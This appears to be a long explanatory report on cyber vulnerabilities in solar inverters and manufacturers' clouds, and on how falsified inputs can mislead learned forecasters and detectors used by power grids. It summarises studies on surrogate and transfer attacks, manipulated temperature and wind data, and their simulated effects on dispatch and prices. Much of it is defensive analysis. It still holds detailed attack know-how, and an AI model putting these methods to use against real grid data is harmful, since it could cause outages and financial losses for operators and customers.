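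Most of these were login pages and administration screens. Some let any visitor read data such as a device's location and current output. The researchers judged that full control might be possible in about 181 cases, or 2% of the total. The total is probably too low, because they counted only systems they could link to a specific plant. But it measures how many systems a stranger can find, and far fewer may let a stranger alter their data.

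The Swiss National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC), a private non-profit organisation, spent about a year testing seven inverters and four energy management systems from eight manufacturers. In September 2026 it reported more than 50 vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, according to Watson's *Schwachstellen bei Solaranlagen gefährden Schweizer Stromnetz*. They included preset passwords, unprotected maintenance access and inadequate encryption. On almost all the inverters, the testers could cut the power fed into the grid to zero without logging in.

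Watson's *Die unterschätzte Blackout-Gefahr durch unsichere Solaranlagen* reports that the testers gained complete control of four of the eleven products. That finding matters most for learned models, because someone with complete control of a device can probably also change the data it sends. The power cuts show only that outsiders can send commands to devices.

NTC did not consider the products fundamentally less secure than other connected devices, and it found no sign of deliberate backdoors. The flaws are serious because Switzerland depends so much on the equipment. On very sunny days, solar power at times covers more than half of the country's electricity use. Most manufacturers responded quickly to the findings, although some fixes were still under way.

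Security also varies between manufacturers. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found they could remotely switch off or reconfigure some solar gateways, but they expected mainly financial harm for systems connected to the grid. Two of the five manufacturers in the study had no vulnerabilities, according to Computer&Automation.

### The second channel

Many inverters have at least two communication channels. The utility uses a standardised interface, while a separate channel carries software updates and sends production data to the owner's phone app. Jay Johnson, chief technology officer of DER Security Corp, told pv magazine that vulnerabilities are often in monitoring devices, phone apps and the programming interfaces behind them, and that these secondary channels effectively act as a backdoor in many devices. His company sells intrusion-detection software for such equipment,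 so it benefits from concern about these vulnerabilities.

Figures from Forescout, another security company, support Johnson's point. Of 93 previously known vulnerabilities in solar products, 38% were in monitoring apps or portals, 25% in cloud systems and only 15% in inverters, according to clever-PV, a cloud-based energy management service. These percentages partly depend on where researchers looked, and a web portal is easier to examine than an installed device. They also don't measure how much power each flaw puts at risk. North American Clean Energy's *Forescout Vedere Labs Uncovers Severe Systemic Security Risks in Global Solar Power* reports that Forescout found another 46 vulnerabilities in products from three of the world's ten leading inverter manufacturers.

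A utility can therefore secure its own interface to an inverter and still receive false data. Updates sent through the second channel determine how the inverter measures and reports its output, so someone who controls that channel could in principle change the readings before they are encrypted and sent to the control room.

### Manufacturers' clouds

NTC considers dependence on a few manufacturers' clouds a greater risk than the devices themselves. Six of the vulnerabilities it found might let an attacker influence thousands of devices at once through a central service. Switzerland had about 338,000 solar installations at the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of 9.5 GW. Four manufacturers supplied about 80% of the inverters installed that year.

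Two cases from 2026 show how one flaw can expose many owners. In the first, researchers found about 100,000 vulnerable microinverters, small inverters typically used with one or two panels, that they could reach through a shared cloud messaging service. The researchers could have shut them down selectively or all at once, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026). Other companies sold the same device under their own brands, so choosing a different brand did not necessarily protect a buyer. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw. In the second case, a login error gave access to Sungrow's cloud, including its administrator accounts. Sungrow is one of the four main suppliers to Switzerland. *Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that the company has closed the gap.

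The manufacturer also has this power. During a commercial dispute, one Chinese company remotely switched off many of its customers' inverters in the US and elsewhere without having to break in, according to Swissinfo's *Cyber flaws in solar systems pose risks to Swiss power grid*. The servers' location can affect who has legal authority over them. A report covered in PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe* assumes that servers outside the EU are common, though it notes that leading manufacturers typically use European ones.

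An expert group advising the European Commission rated three attack routes as high-risk in a report published in autumn 2026. The first is through manufacturers' clouds. The second is a backdoor that a state forces a manufacturer to hide in its products or platform. The third is at large solar plants, where an intruder gets past the firewall protecting remote connections and then moves freely through the site's network. pv magazine's *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) notes that the report reflects a consensus among the experts and is not the Commission's opinion.

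The group judged how much power would be dangerous by the 3,000 MW that the continental European grid keeps in reserve for a sudden loss of generation. That is less than 1% of the EU's solar capacity, or about a third of Switzerland's. An attack would be harder than this comparison suggests, because the panels would have to be producing at full output and the attacker would need to control them all at once. The specialist who spoke to DW thought coordinating access to enough plants would be "tricky". Brian Vad Mathiesen, a professor of energy planning at Aalborg University, told Danish media that an attack on enough home systems could cause local outages but was unlikely to black out the whole country.

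These assessments all concern commands. The risk from false readings in a manufacturer's cloud is less well documented and depends on who uses the readings. Large plants usually send their measurements directly to the grid operator. For rooftop solar, an operator or aggregator might use smart meters, buy data from manufacturers or estimate output from the weather. A forecasting model is exposed to weaknesses in a manufacturer's cloud if it takes data from there, but not if it uses only the utility's own meters.

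### Aggregators and operators' own systems

An aggregator gathers readings from many sites and sends commands back to them. Its forecasts guide its market bids, so false data can cost it money before the grid is in trouble. Breaking into the aggregator gives an attacker access to more readings than breaking into a single meter, because the readings from all its sites pass through it.

Grid operators' own systems hold the most valuable data, including the measurements that state estimation and stability models use. Operators usually protect these systems better than a household protects an inverter, but the connections to them can be weak. Kellerer and colleagues note that some countries connect power plants to control centres through private networks, which attackers can still reach by infecting computers that are indirectly connected to the internet. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the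 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that a private cellular network was also one of the routes into the Polish energy sector in that incident. When sites share passwords, attackers who break into one can get into others, and CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report 2025* describes using the same accounts and passwords at several facilities as common practice in the industry.

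### When nobody breaches a device

A demand forecast depends heavily on temperature, because people use more electricity for heating in cold weather and for cooling in hot weather. Grid operators usually get the next day's temperature forecast from an outside company. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, point out that an operator can keep its trained model safely in-house but still has to feed it this outside data. An attacker who alters the temperature forecast can therefore mislead the model without accessing a meter, an inverter or the operator's network.

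Chen and colleagues consider altering temperature data easier than attacking state estimation or the software that clears the electricity market. However, they altered the data on a computer and did not test how hard it would be to break into a real weather service or intercept its data. They also note that some companies sell demand forecasting as a service, which could let an attacker query a model as a customer and learn how it responds to different temperatures.

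Outsiders may be able to read the weather forecasts that grid models use without breaking into any system, because weather companies sell the same forecasts to many customers. An altered temperature forecast can also be hard to recognise, because forecasts are often wrong by a degree or two and nobody can compare them with the actual temperature until the next day. Other measurements can sometimes confirm or contradict a meter reading, because it describes something that has already happened.

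Changing the data on its way to one operator misleads only that operator, but changing it at the supplier could mislead every customer that relies on it. The Australian forecasting vendor's glitch in August 2025 spread to many plants in the same way.

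## Why do more entry points make a learned model easier to mislead?

Every device that goes online gives attackers another possible way in, and every new kind of sensor gives them another kind of input to alter. Wang and colleagues conclude that learned models in physical systems are therefore easier to attack than models elsewhere. The premises are sound, but they don't establish how far an attacker could move a model's output, which depends on how heavily the model relies on the altered inputs and how many inputs an attacker can alter through a single break-in.

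### What control of a few inputs is worth

The attacker in the 24-reading example could change every reading by 1% and so raise the forecast by 6%. Suppose the attacker can write to only some of the inputs, a subset S. The other inputs stay genuine, so the most that the output of a linear model can shift is

ε × Σ|w|, summed over the inputs in S.

If an attacker can change each reading by up to 1%, controlling six of the 24 readings, each with a weight of 0.25 in size, can shift the model's output by up to 1% × 6 × 0.25 = 1.5%. Controlling a single reading can shift it by up to 0.25%. For a fixed model, more entry points can raise this limit but never lower it.

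The number of inputs matters less when the weights are unequal. If a model put a weight of 1.5 on the latest reading, an attacker who controlled only that reading could shift the forecast by 1.5%, which required six readings in the original example.

A new sensor also changes the model, because engineers have to retrain it to use the extra input. If the model averages its sensors' readings, adding sensors makes each one less useful to an attacker. With ten sensors, each has a weight of 0.1, so a 1% change to one reading moves the output by 0.1%. With 1,000 sensors, the same change moves it by 0.001%. The weights sum to 1 in both cases, so even an attacker who changes every reading by 1% can shift the output by only 1%.

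For a neural network, the equivalent of Σ|w| is the sum of the sizes of its slopes. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard networks this sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so four times as many inputs would double the damage from small changes. The proof covers networks before training, and the paper is mainly about images. Its experiments suggest that training against adversarial examples can remove the dependence on the number of inputs.

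### How likely is a break-in, and how large?

Suppose a grid has 1,000 devices, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting into each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker gets into none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of getting into at least one is about 63%. With 100 devices, that chance would be about 10%.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, but for any small probability, at least one break-in becomes almost certain as the fleet grows. It will probably be small, though. In a fleet of 1,000, the attacker gets one device on average, and the chance of getting ten or more is about 1 in 9 million.

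Independence is the weak point in this calculation. Devices of the same model run the same software, so an attacker who has found a way into one has often found a way into all of them. A manufacturer's cloud can have the same effect even if every device is secure. Suppose that the only way in is through one cloud that serves all 1,000 devices, and that the cloud also has a 0.1% chance of falling to an attacker:

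| | 1,000 independent devices | One cloud serving all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of devices the attacker gets | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of getting at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of getting ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

The shared cloud makes a break-in much less likely but makes a large break-in about 9,000 times more likely. A real grid has both kinds of risk, since an attacker can attack the devices or the cloud.

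Seven solar inverter brands could each remotely control more than 10 GW of installed capacity, according to pv Europe. The figure comes from *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, a report that the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade body SolarPower Europe. Forescout found flaws, since fixed, that could have given an attacker full control of a whole fleet of inverters. Both findings are about control of the equipment, so they matter for a learned model only if its data takes the same route as the control commands.

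### When large numbers work against the attacker

Compromising one solar installation has little effect, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Lack of safety standards jeopardizes grid stability*. Falsifying one meter also has little effect if the model uses only a total. If 1% of equal-sized meters each misreport by 10%, the total changes by 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. To change it by 1%, an attacker would have to falsify a tenth of all the meters by 10% each, or make 1% of them report double their true values.

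A model can magnify the error that remains. Suppose the 24-reading forecaster takes total demand in each of the last 24 hours as its input. Its weights can multiply a well-chosen error by six, provided that the meters report too much in the fourteen hours with positive weights and too little in the other ten. The effect then depends on whose readings the attacker controls:

| Who misreports by 10% | Change in each hourly total | Largest shift in the forecast |
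|---|---|---|
| 1% of equal-sized meters | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| One factory that uses 5% of the power | 0.5% | 3% |
| All meters behind a cloud that covers 30% of demand | 3% | 18% |

Breaking into household meters one at a time is a poor way to mislead a demand forecast. Compromising a large customer works better, and compromising a shared system works better still. Adding up readings protects a model only if no single attacker controls a large share of the total.

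Extra sensors can also expose a false reading. If someone falsifies one of three perfect thermometers placed side by side, the other two will still agree with each other but not with it. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) proves a version of this for linear systems. If the operator can still work out the system's state after losing any 2q measurements, they can detect up to 2q false sensors and correct up to q, so an attacker must falsify at least 2q + 1 to stay hidden.

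Any one of the three thermometers is enough to know the temperature, so 2q is 2 and the operator can correct one false thermometer. If two were false and agreed with each other, the operator would see that they conflicted with the third but couldn't tell which were wrong. Three false thermometers could go undetected. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes conditions in which the true state is recoverable even when more than half the sensors are false.

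Real sensors are noisy, however. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) notes that even uncompromised sensors give slightly different readings, so a simple majority vote no longer works. If two uncompromised thermometers read 20.0 °C and 20.3 °C and an attacker controls a third, the median of the three readings will lie between those two values. The attacker can still choose where in that range it falls. Redundancy therefore stops large falsifications more reliably than the small ones in an adversarial example.

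Redundant sensors can make a learned model easier to mislead if it takes them as separate inputs and nothing compares them. Suppose demand rises by 10 MW for each degree, and a forecaster has two thermometers that almost always agree. Weights of 5 and 5 fit the past data well, but so do weights of 30 and −20, because both pairs sum to 10. An attacker who raises the first thermometer's reading by half a degree shifts the forecast by 2.5 MW with weights of 5 and 5, and by 15 MW with weights of 30 and −20. With only one thermometer, the shift would have been 5 MW. Training with a penalty on large weights, a standard technique, pushes the model towards equal weights.

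The protection also disappears if all the sensors send their data through one cloud, because a single break-in can then falsify every reading consistently.

### Shifting one forecast by altering another series

A model that forecasts many meters at once can learn that some meters' readings rise and fall together, and use one meter's readings to forecast another's. An attacker may then be able to mislead the forecast for meter A by falsifying only meter B's readings.

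Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, demonstrated indirect attacks on a neural network that forecasts ten series jointly. The attacker knew the whole model. In the test on electricity data, the researchers left the history of one target series unchanged and altered the histories of some of the other nine. They measured the damage with a loss that scores a forecast's whole range of likely values, not only its central one.

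Altering one of the nine series raised the loss on the target by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. A second version of the attack, which chooses the series partly at random, raised the loss by 50% while altering at most one series on average. Protecting the meter an operator cares about is therefore not enough if the model also relies on neighbouring meters.

The same model was much harder to attack this way on road-traffic data. Under the first version of the attack, altering one or three series slightly improved the forecasts, while altering five raised the loss by 21%. The traffic test had two target series instead of one, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the effect one series can have on another seems to depend heavily on the data, and an operator would have to measure it for each model.

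Later work shows that an attacker may need to alter only a few series, at only a few points in time. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, attacked networks that forecast building demand from 72 hours of past demand and weather. Their attack alters only the weather values for which the network's slopes are steepest. Altering ten values at each step raised the squared error 2.4 times as much as a standard attack for one type of network, and 3.4 times as much for the other.

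Altering more values brought diminishing returns. Across the seven building types and two networks, altering ten values did between 34% and 70% of the damage that altering 100 did. Chao and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness is concentrated in a small part of the weather data. These figures may overstate the damage ten values can do, because the attack picks its values afresh at each step and could alter more than ten in total.

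The researchers then used the false forecasts to plan how to restore power after a simulated blackout in a distribution network split into four sections. Altering four to eight values made the plan fail in three sections, leaving 81% of the load without power in the worst one. The fourth section was unaffected.

The failures happened largely because the simulated network had so little spare capacity. In the worst section, the plan expected 2,822 kW of demand and actual demand was 2,844 kW, a difference of less than 1%. Ordinary forecasts can easily miss by more than that. For example, the office-building forecaster that Chen and colleagues attacked in 2018 was off by 5.29% on clean data. The simulation assumed that forecasts were accurate apart from the attack, but a plan with so little margin would probably have failed at some point without an attacker.

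### Which models are exposed

The most exposed models depend on a few influential inputs, or on many inputs that arrive through one shared system. For example, a demand forecaster might rely on a single purchased temperature forecast. A solar forecaster might use readings from thousands of separate inverters but receive them all through one manufacturer's cloud.

A model is much less exposed if it uses only the total of many independent meters, or if its inputs have first passed a comparison between independent sensors. Some models don't use household devices. In the arrangement Chao and colleagues describe, demand data comes from substations, so a hacked smart meter could not falsify it. Attack detectors are a separate case, because altering a few plant sensors can sometimes hide an attack from them.

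The number of connected devices is a poor measure of a model's exposure. Ten thousand new meters may add little exposure if the model receives only their total, while one new weather feed may add a lot. A better measure would group the inputs by the company or system that delivers them, then add up the sizes of the model's slopes within each group, where a slope is how much the output changes per unit change in an input. A single break-in could move the output furthest through the group with the largest sum, at least for small changes to the inputs.

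### What reading alone gives an attacker

Someone who can only read grid data can use a surrogate model to develop an attack, then carry it out later through a different entry point. To train the surrogate, the attacker collects past inputs along with either the target model's outputs or what happened afterwards, such as actual demand. If the two models have learned similar relationships, changes that mislead the surrogate will also mislead the target. Researchers call this transfer.

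The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate, because in the 24-reading example the attacker needs only the sign of each weight. If the surrogate gets 18 of the 24 signs right, the 18 correct changes raise the forecast by 4.5% and the six wrong ones lower it by 1.5%. The net rise is 3%, half of what full knowledge would give. Guessing would get 12 signs right on average, and with 12 right the changes cancel out.

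An early test on power data found that attacks prepared on one model kept much of their effect when used on another. Mode and Hoque prepared attacks on each of three neural networks that forecast household power consumption, then applied them to the other two. Forecast errors rose by 6.6–10.8% with the single-step method and by 11.2–18.7% with the 200-step method. The transferred 200-step attacks did 51–83% of the damage of attacks prepared on the target itself.

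All three networks were trained on the same three years of data from the same house, which is close to ideal for the attacker. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), the drawback of a surrogate is that its training data must closely resemble the target's. Access to past readings is therefore valuable even to someone who can't yet change anything.

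The surrogate may also need to resemble the target in what it forecasts. In the electricity test by Liu and colleagues, changes prepared on a model that forecasts each series separately harmed the joint model only about a third as much as changes prepared on the joint model itself. A surrogate that treats each series alone can't show how one series affects another.

A model can withstand a weak transferred attack without being robust. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) tested detectors on public data from a power-system testbed. A simulated quantum classifier had an F1 score of 0.56 on clean data, where chance was 0.50. A transferred attack lowered its score only to 0.52, but a white-box attack lowered it to 0.01, meaning it got almost every answer wrong.

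This detector was already hardly better than guessing, so the transferred attack could not lower its accuracy much. The researchers also found that a badly fitted surrogate made attacks between two of the models appear more than four times as strong in one direction as in the other. Fitting the surrogate properly removed the difference. Transfer results therefore depend partly on how well someone trained the surrogate, and a more skilful attacker might do better.

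Software can infer which appliances a household is using from its total electricity consumption, and so suggest when people are at home. *Preventing Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Privacy Invasion* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial examples to defend against this. The method makes small changes to a household's readings that hide its appliance use but sum to zero over the billing period, so the bill stays correct. Changes designed to mislead one model also misled others. Because the changes cancel out, a check on monthly totals can miss them.

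An attacker who intercepts network traffic may still be unable to read the data in it, because industrial controllers often pack many unlabelled values into one message, in a layout that differs from plant to plant. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 129-byte message that could be divided into separate values in about 10³⁸ ways. The software it describes finds messages that recur regularly, searches for the most plausible division, and identifies each value by comparing it with the plant's archived records.

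The software is meant for defenders, who often lack a full view of their own plant. In one water-treatment testbed, more than 95% of the messages carrying sensor readings and equipment states traveled between controllers, in traffic that the supervisory records don't cover. An eavesdropper would have a harder time than these defenders, because they would also need to get the archived records to tell which value is which. The method works only on unencrypted messages with a stable layout, and its tests on recovering values used water systems, not power grids. Still, it suggests that an undocumented message format does little to protect unencrypted data from a patient intruder.

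### An attack prepared from a detector's past answers

*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows what an attacker might achieve with a surrogate model and a partial view of the grid. The target is a learned detector that a control centre uses to identify transmission lines an attacker has cut or tampered with. The attacker wants the detector to miss those lines and flag intact ones instead.

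The attacker knows the layout and electrical properties of the lines in the targeted area and has past measurements from that area and its surroundings. They don't know the detector's design and never query it, but they have eavesdropped on its past outputs, including its confidence about each line. They use this information to train a surrogate. During the attack, they damage lines, block measurements from the targeted area and falsify some readings just outside it. This is another indirect attack, since the false readings come from places next to the damaged lines.

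Ren and colleagues tested the attack on two standard simulated grids with 30 and 118 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads connect. The attacker could falsify up to nine readings by up to 25% each. The table shows how well the detector then located the damaged lines, as an F1 score:

| False data | 30-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | 0.749 |
| Random changes | 0.720 | 0.714 |
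| Best attack that queries the detector | 0.535 | 0.656 |
| Ren and colleagues' attack, without queries | 0.517 | 0.627 |

Random changes within the same limits did much less damage, so most of the damage came from choosing the changes well. The surrogate agreed with the detector on 88% of its decisions about individual lines in the smaller grid and 89% in the larger one. That was enough for attacks built on the surrogate to match or beat attacks that could query the detector directly, except when the attacker could alter more than nine readings in the smaller grid.

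In the smaller grid, the main effect was false alarms. The share of intact lines that the detector flagged as damaged rose from 5% to 50%, while the share of damaged lines that it missed rose from 30% to 44%. The larger grid was more resistant, with three altered readings lowering the score by only 0.06, compared with 0.22 in the smaller grid.

The attacker needs little knowledge of the detector but extensive access to the grid. Few intruders could damage power lines, block one set of measurements and falsify another within the same monitoring cycle. A 25% limit on changes to readings is also generous, since it lets 100 MW become 125 MW. The researchers suggest pairing the detector with a check that measurements obey the laws of power flow, which could expose physically inconsistent changes. They also suggest encrypting the detector's confidence scores or reporting them less precisely, which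 would make the surrogate harder to train.

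## What do falsified inputs do to forecasts of demand, wind, solar power and prices?

Most experiments on forecasters measure only the forecast error, but an operator also needs to know its effects. A 5% error might have almost no effect or might cause a power cut, depending on its timing, its direction and how much the grid can adjust. The more useful experiments also feed the false forecast into a simulated grid or factory.

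### Demand forecasts with altered temperatures

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three kinds of neural network to forecast Switzerland's hourly demand, which mostly lay between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The networks' inputs were past demand, calendar data and weather forecasts for several Swiss cities. The researchers changed only the temperatures.

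The attacker could alter each temperature by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) and knew the type of network but not its parameters. One version of the attack used a surrogate model. The other queried the forecaster itself, nudging each temperature up and down to see how the forecast responded. The table shows the average forecast error:

| Type of network | Clean data | Attack through a surrogate | Attack through queries |
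|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Recurrent | 1.6% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 1.5% | 9.0% | 11.9% |

The researchers trained the surrogate on the same data as the target, which gave the attacker an advantage. Despite the usual errors in weather forecasts, the networks' forecasts were within 2% of actual demand on average. But when the attacker chose the errors, a change of only 1 °F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours.

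Chen and colleagues then simulated what an operator would do with the false forecasts. The operator decides a day ahead which power stations to run, because large ones can take hours to start. The simulated system had seven generators with a combined capacity of 11,900 MW, enough to cover the highest demand. The operator kept a reserve of 3% of forecast demand, or about 240 MW on a forecast of 8,000 MW, but the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW.

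The operator therefore left too many generators off. Over 70 days, it had to cut off some customers on 19 days under the surrogate attack and on 22 under the query attack. On at least 60 days, the running generators could not change their output fast enough to follow actual demand.

Raising the forecast did less harm, because the operator merely ran more generators than it needed. Small temperature changes added little to the cost, but larger ones sometimes added four or five times the normal hourly operating cost, or roughly a fifth of the normal daily cost.

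The simulation omitted power-line limits. Chen and colleagues added them in a follow-up, which gave each location on a standard 14-bus test grid its own demand forecast. Clean forecasts never led to power cuts. Over 122 test days, falsifying the forecast for a single location caused cuts on more than 40 days. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could alter temperature data by 5 °F caused them on more than 100 days. Total capacity was over 1.5 times the yearly peak, but spare generators can't prevent cuts unless they are switched on.

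These figures probably overstate the danger to a real grid. The simulated operator made one plan a day ahead and could not revise it. Real operators update their forecasts as the day approaches, and many can start fast generators or import electricity. An attacker would have to falsify the later forecasts too, when actual temperatures are already coming in.

### Wind and solar forecasts

Weather data matters even more to wind and solar forecasts, because weather directly determines output. *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023) describes an attack that alters weather forecasts from an outside provider, and simulates how the resulting errors affect the operation of a 30-bus grid. The effects included severe economic losses and, at worst, collapse of the simulated system.

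*Assessment of spatiotemporally coordinated cyberattacks on renewable energy forecasting* (Ruan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reached similar conclusions on a 39-bus grid. The attacker chooses which sites to target and when, so that the errors reinforce one another. For example, suppose ten equal wind farms each have a forecast error of 10%. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving the forecast for the total typically off by about 3%, but an attacker who pushes all ten forecasts the same way makes the total off by the full 10%. Neighbouring farms share the same weather, so their ordinary errors cancel less than this, but an attacker can still remove the cancellation that remains.

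For solar power, Kortmann and Cramer cite an earlier study in which gradient-based attacks caused large errors in forecasts of sunlight. Some solar forecasting models use photographs of the sky, so an attacker could apply methods developed for images to them with little adaptation. *FEMUS-Nowcast* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind designed to withstand adversarial attacks.

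Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, reported some of the largest effects on any forecaster. Their neural network predicts wind speed one to three hours ahead from readings over the past four hours. The attacker knows the whole model and limits the change to each input to a percentage of its value. The table shows how far the forecast moved on average:

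| Largest change to each input | 1 hour ahead | 2 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 16% | 36% |
| 5% | 66% | 76% | 114% |
| 10% | 98% | 137% | 189% |

A forecast that repeated the latest reading would change by 1% when that reading changed by 1%. This network multiplied the change by 13 even at the shortest horizon, about twice the amplification in the 24-reading example.

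Yang and colleagues note that low wind speeds inflate the percentages, because a small absolute change is then a large relative one. Turbines also produce little or no power in very light wind, so some of these errors would hardly matter to a grid. The absolute figures are more informative. In a summer test with a 5% limit, the one-hour forecast moved by an average of 3.0 m/s, while the network's average error on clean summer data was 0.2 m/s.

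The average wind speed in that test was 6.5 m/s. Wind power grows roughly with the cube of wind speed until a turbine reaches its maximum output, so a forecast that was 3.0 m/s too high at that speed would roughly triple the expected power. Yang and colleagues did not simulate how a grid would respond.

### Why one wind forecaster resisted attack and another failed

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues attacked two different forecasters, with the same limit on how much they could change the inputs. The first was a set of LSTM networks, one for each of ten Australian wind farms. Each network predicted its farm's output over the next eight hours from forecast wind speeds and the farm's measured output over the past 12 hours. The second was a convolutional network, a design widely used for images, which predicted wind power for all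 of Germany from weather maps.

The attacker knew both models and could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 m/s. Heinrich and colleagues chose this limit because a change this small should never alter a typical turbine's output by more than 10% of its maximum. A larger shift in the forecast would therefore reflect a flaw in the model rather than the change in wind.

They tested untargeted attacks and several kinds with a specific goal. Some pulled the forecast towards a chosen shape, such as steadily rising output or a zigzag. Others, which they call semi-targeted, were designed to make the forecast as wrong as possible within a chosen range, so that it would still look plausible.

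Measuring the success of these attacks is awkward. An attack can miss its target and still ruin the forecast, or come close to its target without doing much harm. Heinrich and colleagues therefore calculate two scores for a targeted attack, each capped at 1:

performance = exp(1 − error under attack / error without attack)

deformation = exp(1 − distance from the attacker's target before the attack / distance after it)

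If an attack doubles the forecast error, the performance score is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The deformation score is also about 0.37 if the attack halves the forecast's distance from the attacker's target. For semi-targeted attacks, that distance is how far the forecast lies outside the attacker's chosen range. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either one is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.18.

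The table shows forecast errors as a percentage of installed capacity and the lowest total score across all attacks with a goal. Adversarial training means training a model on falsified inputs.

| | Wind farms, ordinary training | Wind farms, adversarial training | Germany, ordinary training | Germany, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 12.9% | 13.2% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
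| Error with random noise | 13.0% | 13.3% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Error under untargeted attack | 15.3% | 15.0% | 46.2% | 7.8% |
| Lowest total score | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The German model was more accurate than the other on clean data but far more fragile. Without adversarial training, its total score was 0.10 or less for every target and range, and the attacker could make it forecast almost any shape, including the zigzag. Its error rose by 41 percentage points, although the altered wind should have changed actual output by no more than 10 points.

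The wind-farm models mostly responded as a real wind farm would. In one example, the attacker had to change wind speeds by up to about 10 m/s to bring the forecast close to the chosen shape, and the falsified wind speeds then often had a similar shape to the false forecast. An operator would have a good chance of noticing such wind data.

Heinrich and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the number of inputs. Each map has 100 × 85 cells, and the German model uses five hourly maps for each hour it forecasts, so an attacker can alter 42,500 values. For a wind farm, the attacker can alter only a short series of wind speeds, one for each hour of the forecast. If the square-root rule for linear models held here, chosen errors would shift the output about three times as far as random ones with eight inputs, and about 200 times as far with 42,500. The results fit this pattern: random noise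 hardly affected either model, but chosen changes severely distorted the forecasts of the one with many inputs.

The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the two models also differed in design, country and task. The wind-farm models also used 12 hours of measured output, which the attacker could not alter, while the German model used only forecast wind. A fairer test would vary only the size of the maps.

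The performance scores also depend on each model's original error, so a more accurate model can score worse for the same increase in error. The wind-farm models' error rose by 2.4 percentage points. That increase would give a score of about 0.83 if the original error were 12.9%, but only 0.63 if it were 5.2%. This bias is far too small to explain the gap between these two models, but it could mislead an operator choosing between models with closer scores.

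Altering 42,500 values instead of eight may still take only one break-in if all the maps arrive in one file from one weather service. Heinrich and colleagues also mention online markets for energy data as a possible future route for tampered inputs. They suggest adding up forecasts for individual farms instead of using maps of a whole country, but they did not test whether that would be as accurate.

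### Price forecasts and flexible factories

A factory that can store its product can save money by producing more when electricity is cheap. To do so, it needs a forecast of the next day's prices. Kortmann and Cramer tested how much of this saving an attacker could eliminate.

The researchers trained a convolutional network on German day-ahead prices from 2023 and 2024, keeping November 2024 for testing. It predicts all 24 hourly prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind. The attacker knows the model and alters these inputs. Changes of more than 0.1 standard deviations stood out on a graph, so they treated 0.1 as the limit for a hidden attack.

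A mirrored attack, which makes expensive hours look cheap, cost the factory more than an untargeted attack, even though the untargeted attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large. With input changes of 0.5 standard deviations, the mirrored attack wiped out the savings of the most flexible factories, while every factory kept more than 70% of its savings under the untargeted attack.

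A small example shows how the larger error can be the cheaper one. Suppose a factory must run for two of the next four hours and uses 1 MWh in each. It picks the two hours with the lowest forecast prices but pays the true prices:

| | True prices | Every forecast €50 too high | Forecast mirrored about the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | €40 | €90 | €100 |
| Hour 2 | €60 | €110 | €80 |
| Hour 3 | €80 | €130 | €60 |
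| Hour 4 | €100 | €150 | €40 |
| Average forecast error | €0 | €50 | €40 |
| Hours the factory chooses | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| What it actually pays | €100 | €100 | €180 |

Raising every forecast price by the same amount leaves the cheapest hours unchanged, so the factory loses nothing. The mirrored forecast has a smaller average error but raises the bill by 80%. Untargeted attacks often resemble the uniform increase, because shifting the whole price curve up or down is an effective way to increase the forecast error.

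The same reasoning explains why small attacks do so little. The best schedule stays the same until the forecast changes enough to make a different schedule look cheaper. For four industrial processes that use electricity to produce metals or chemicals, Kortmann and Cramer calculated the monthly saving from flexible production and the extra cost of the mirrored attack:

| Process | Saving without attack | Extra cost, hidden attack (0.1) | Extra cost, conspicuous attack (0.5) |
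|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and caustic soda | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

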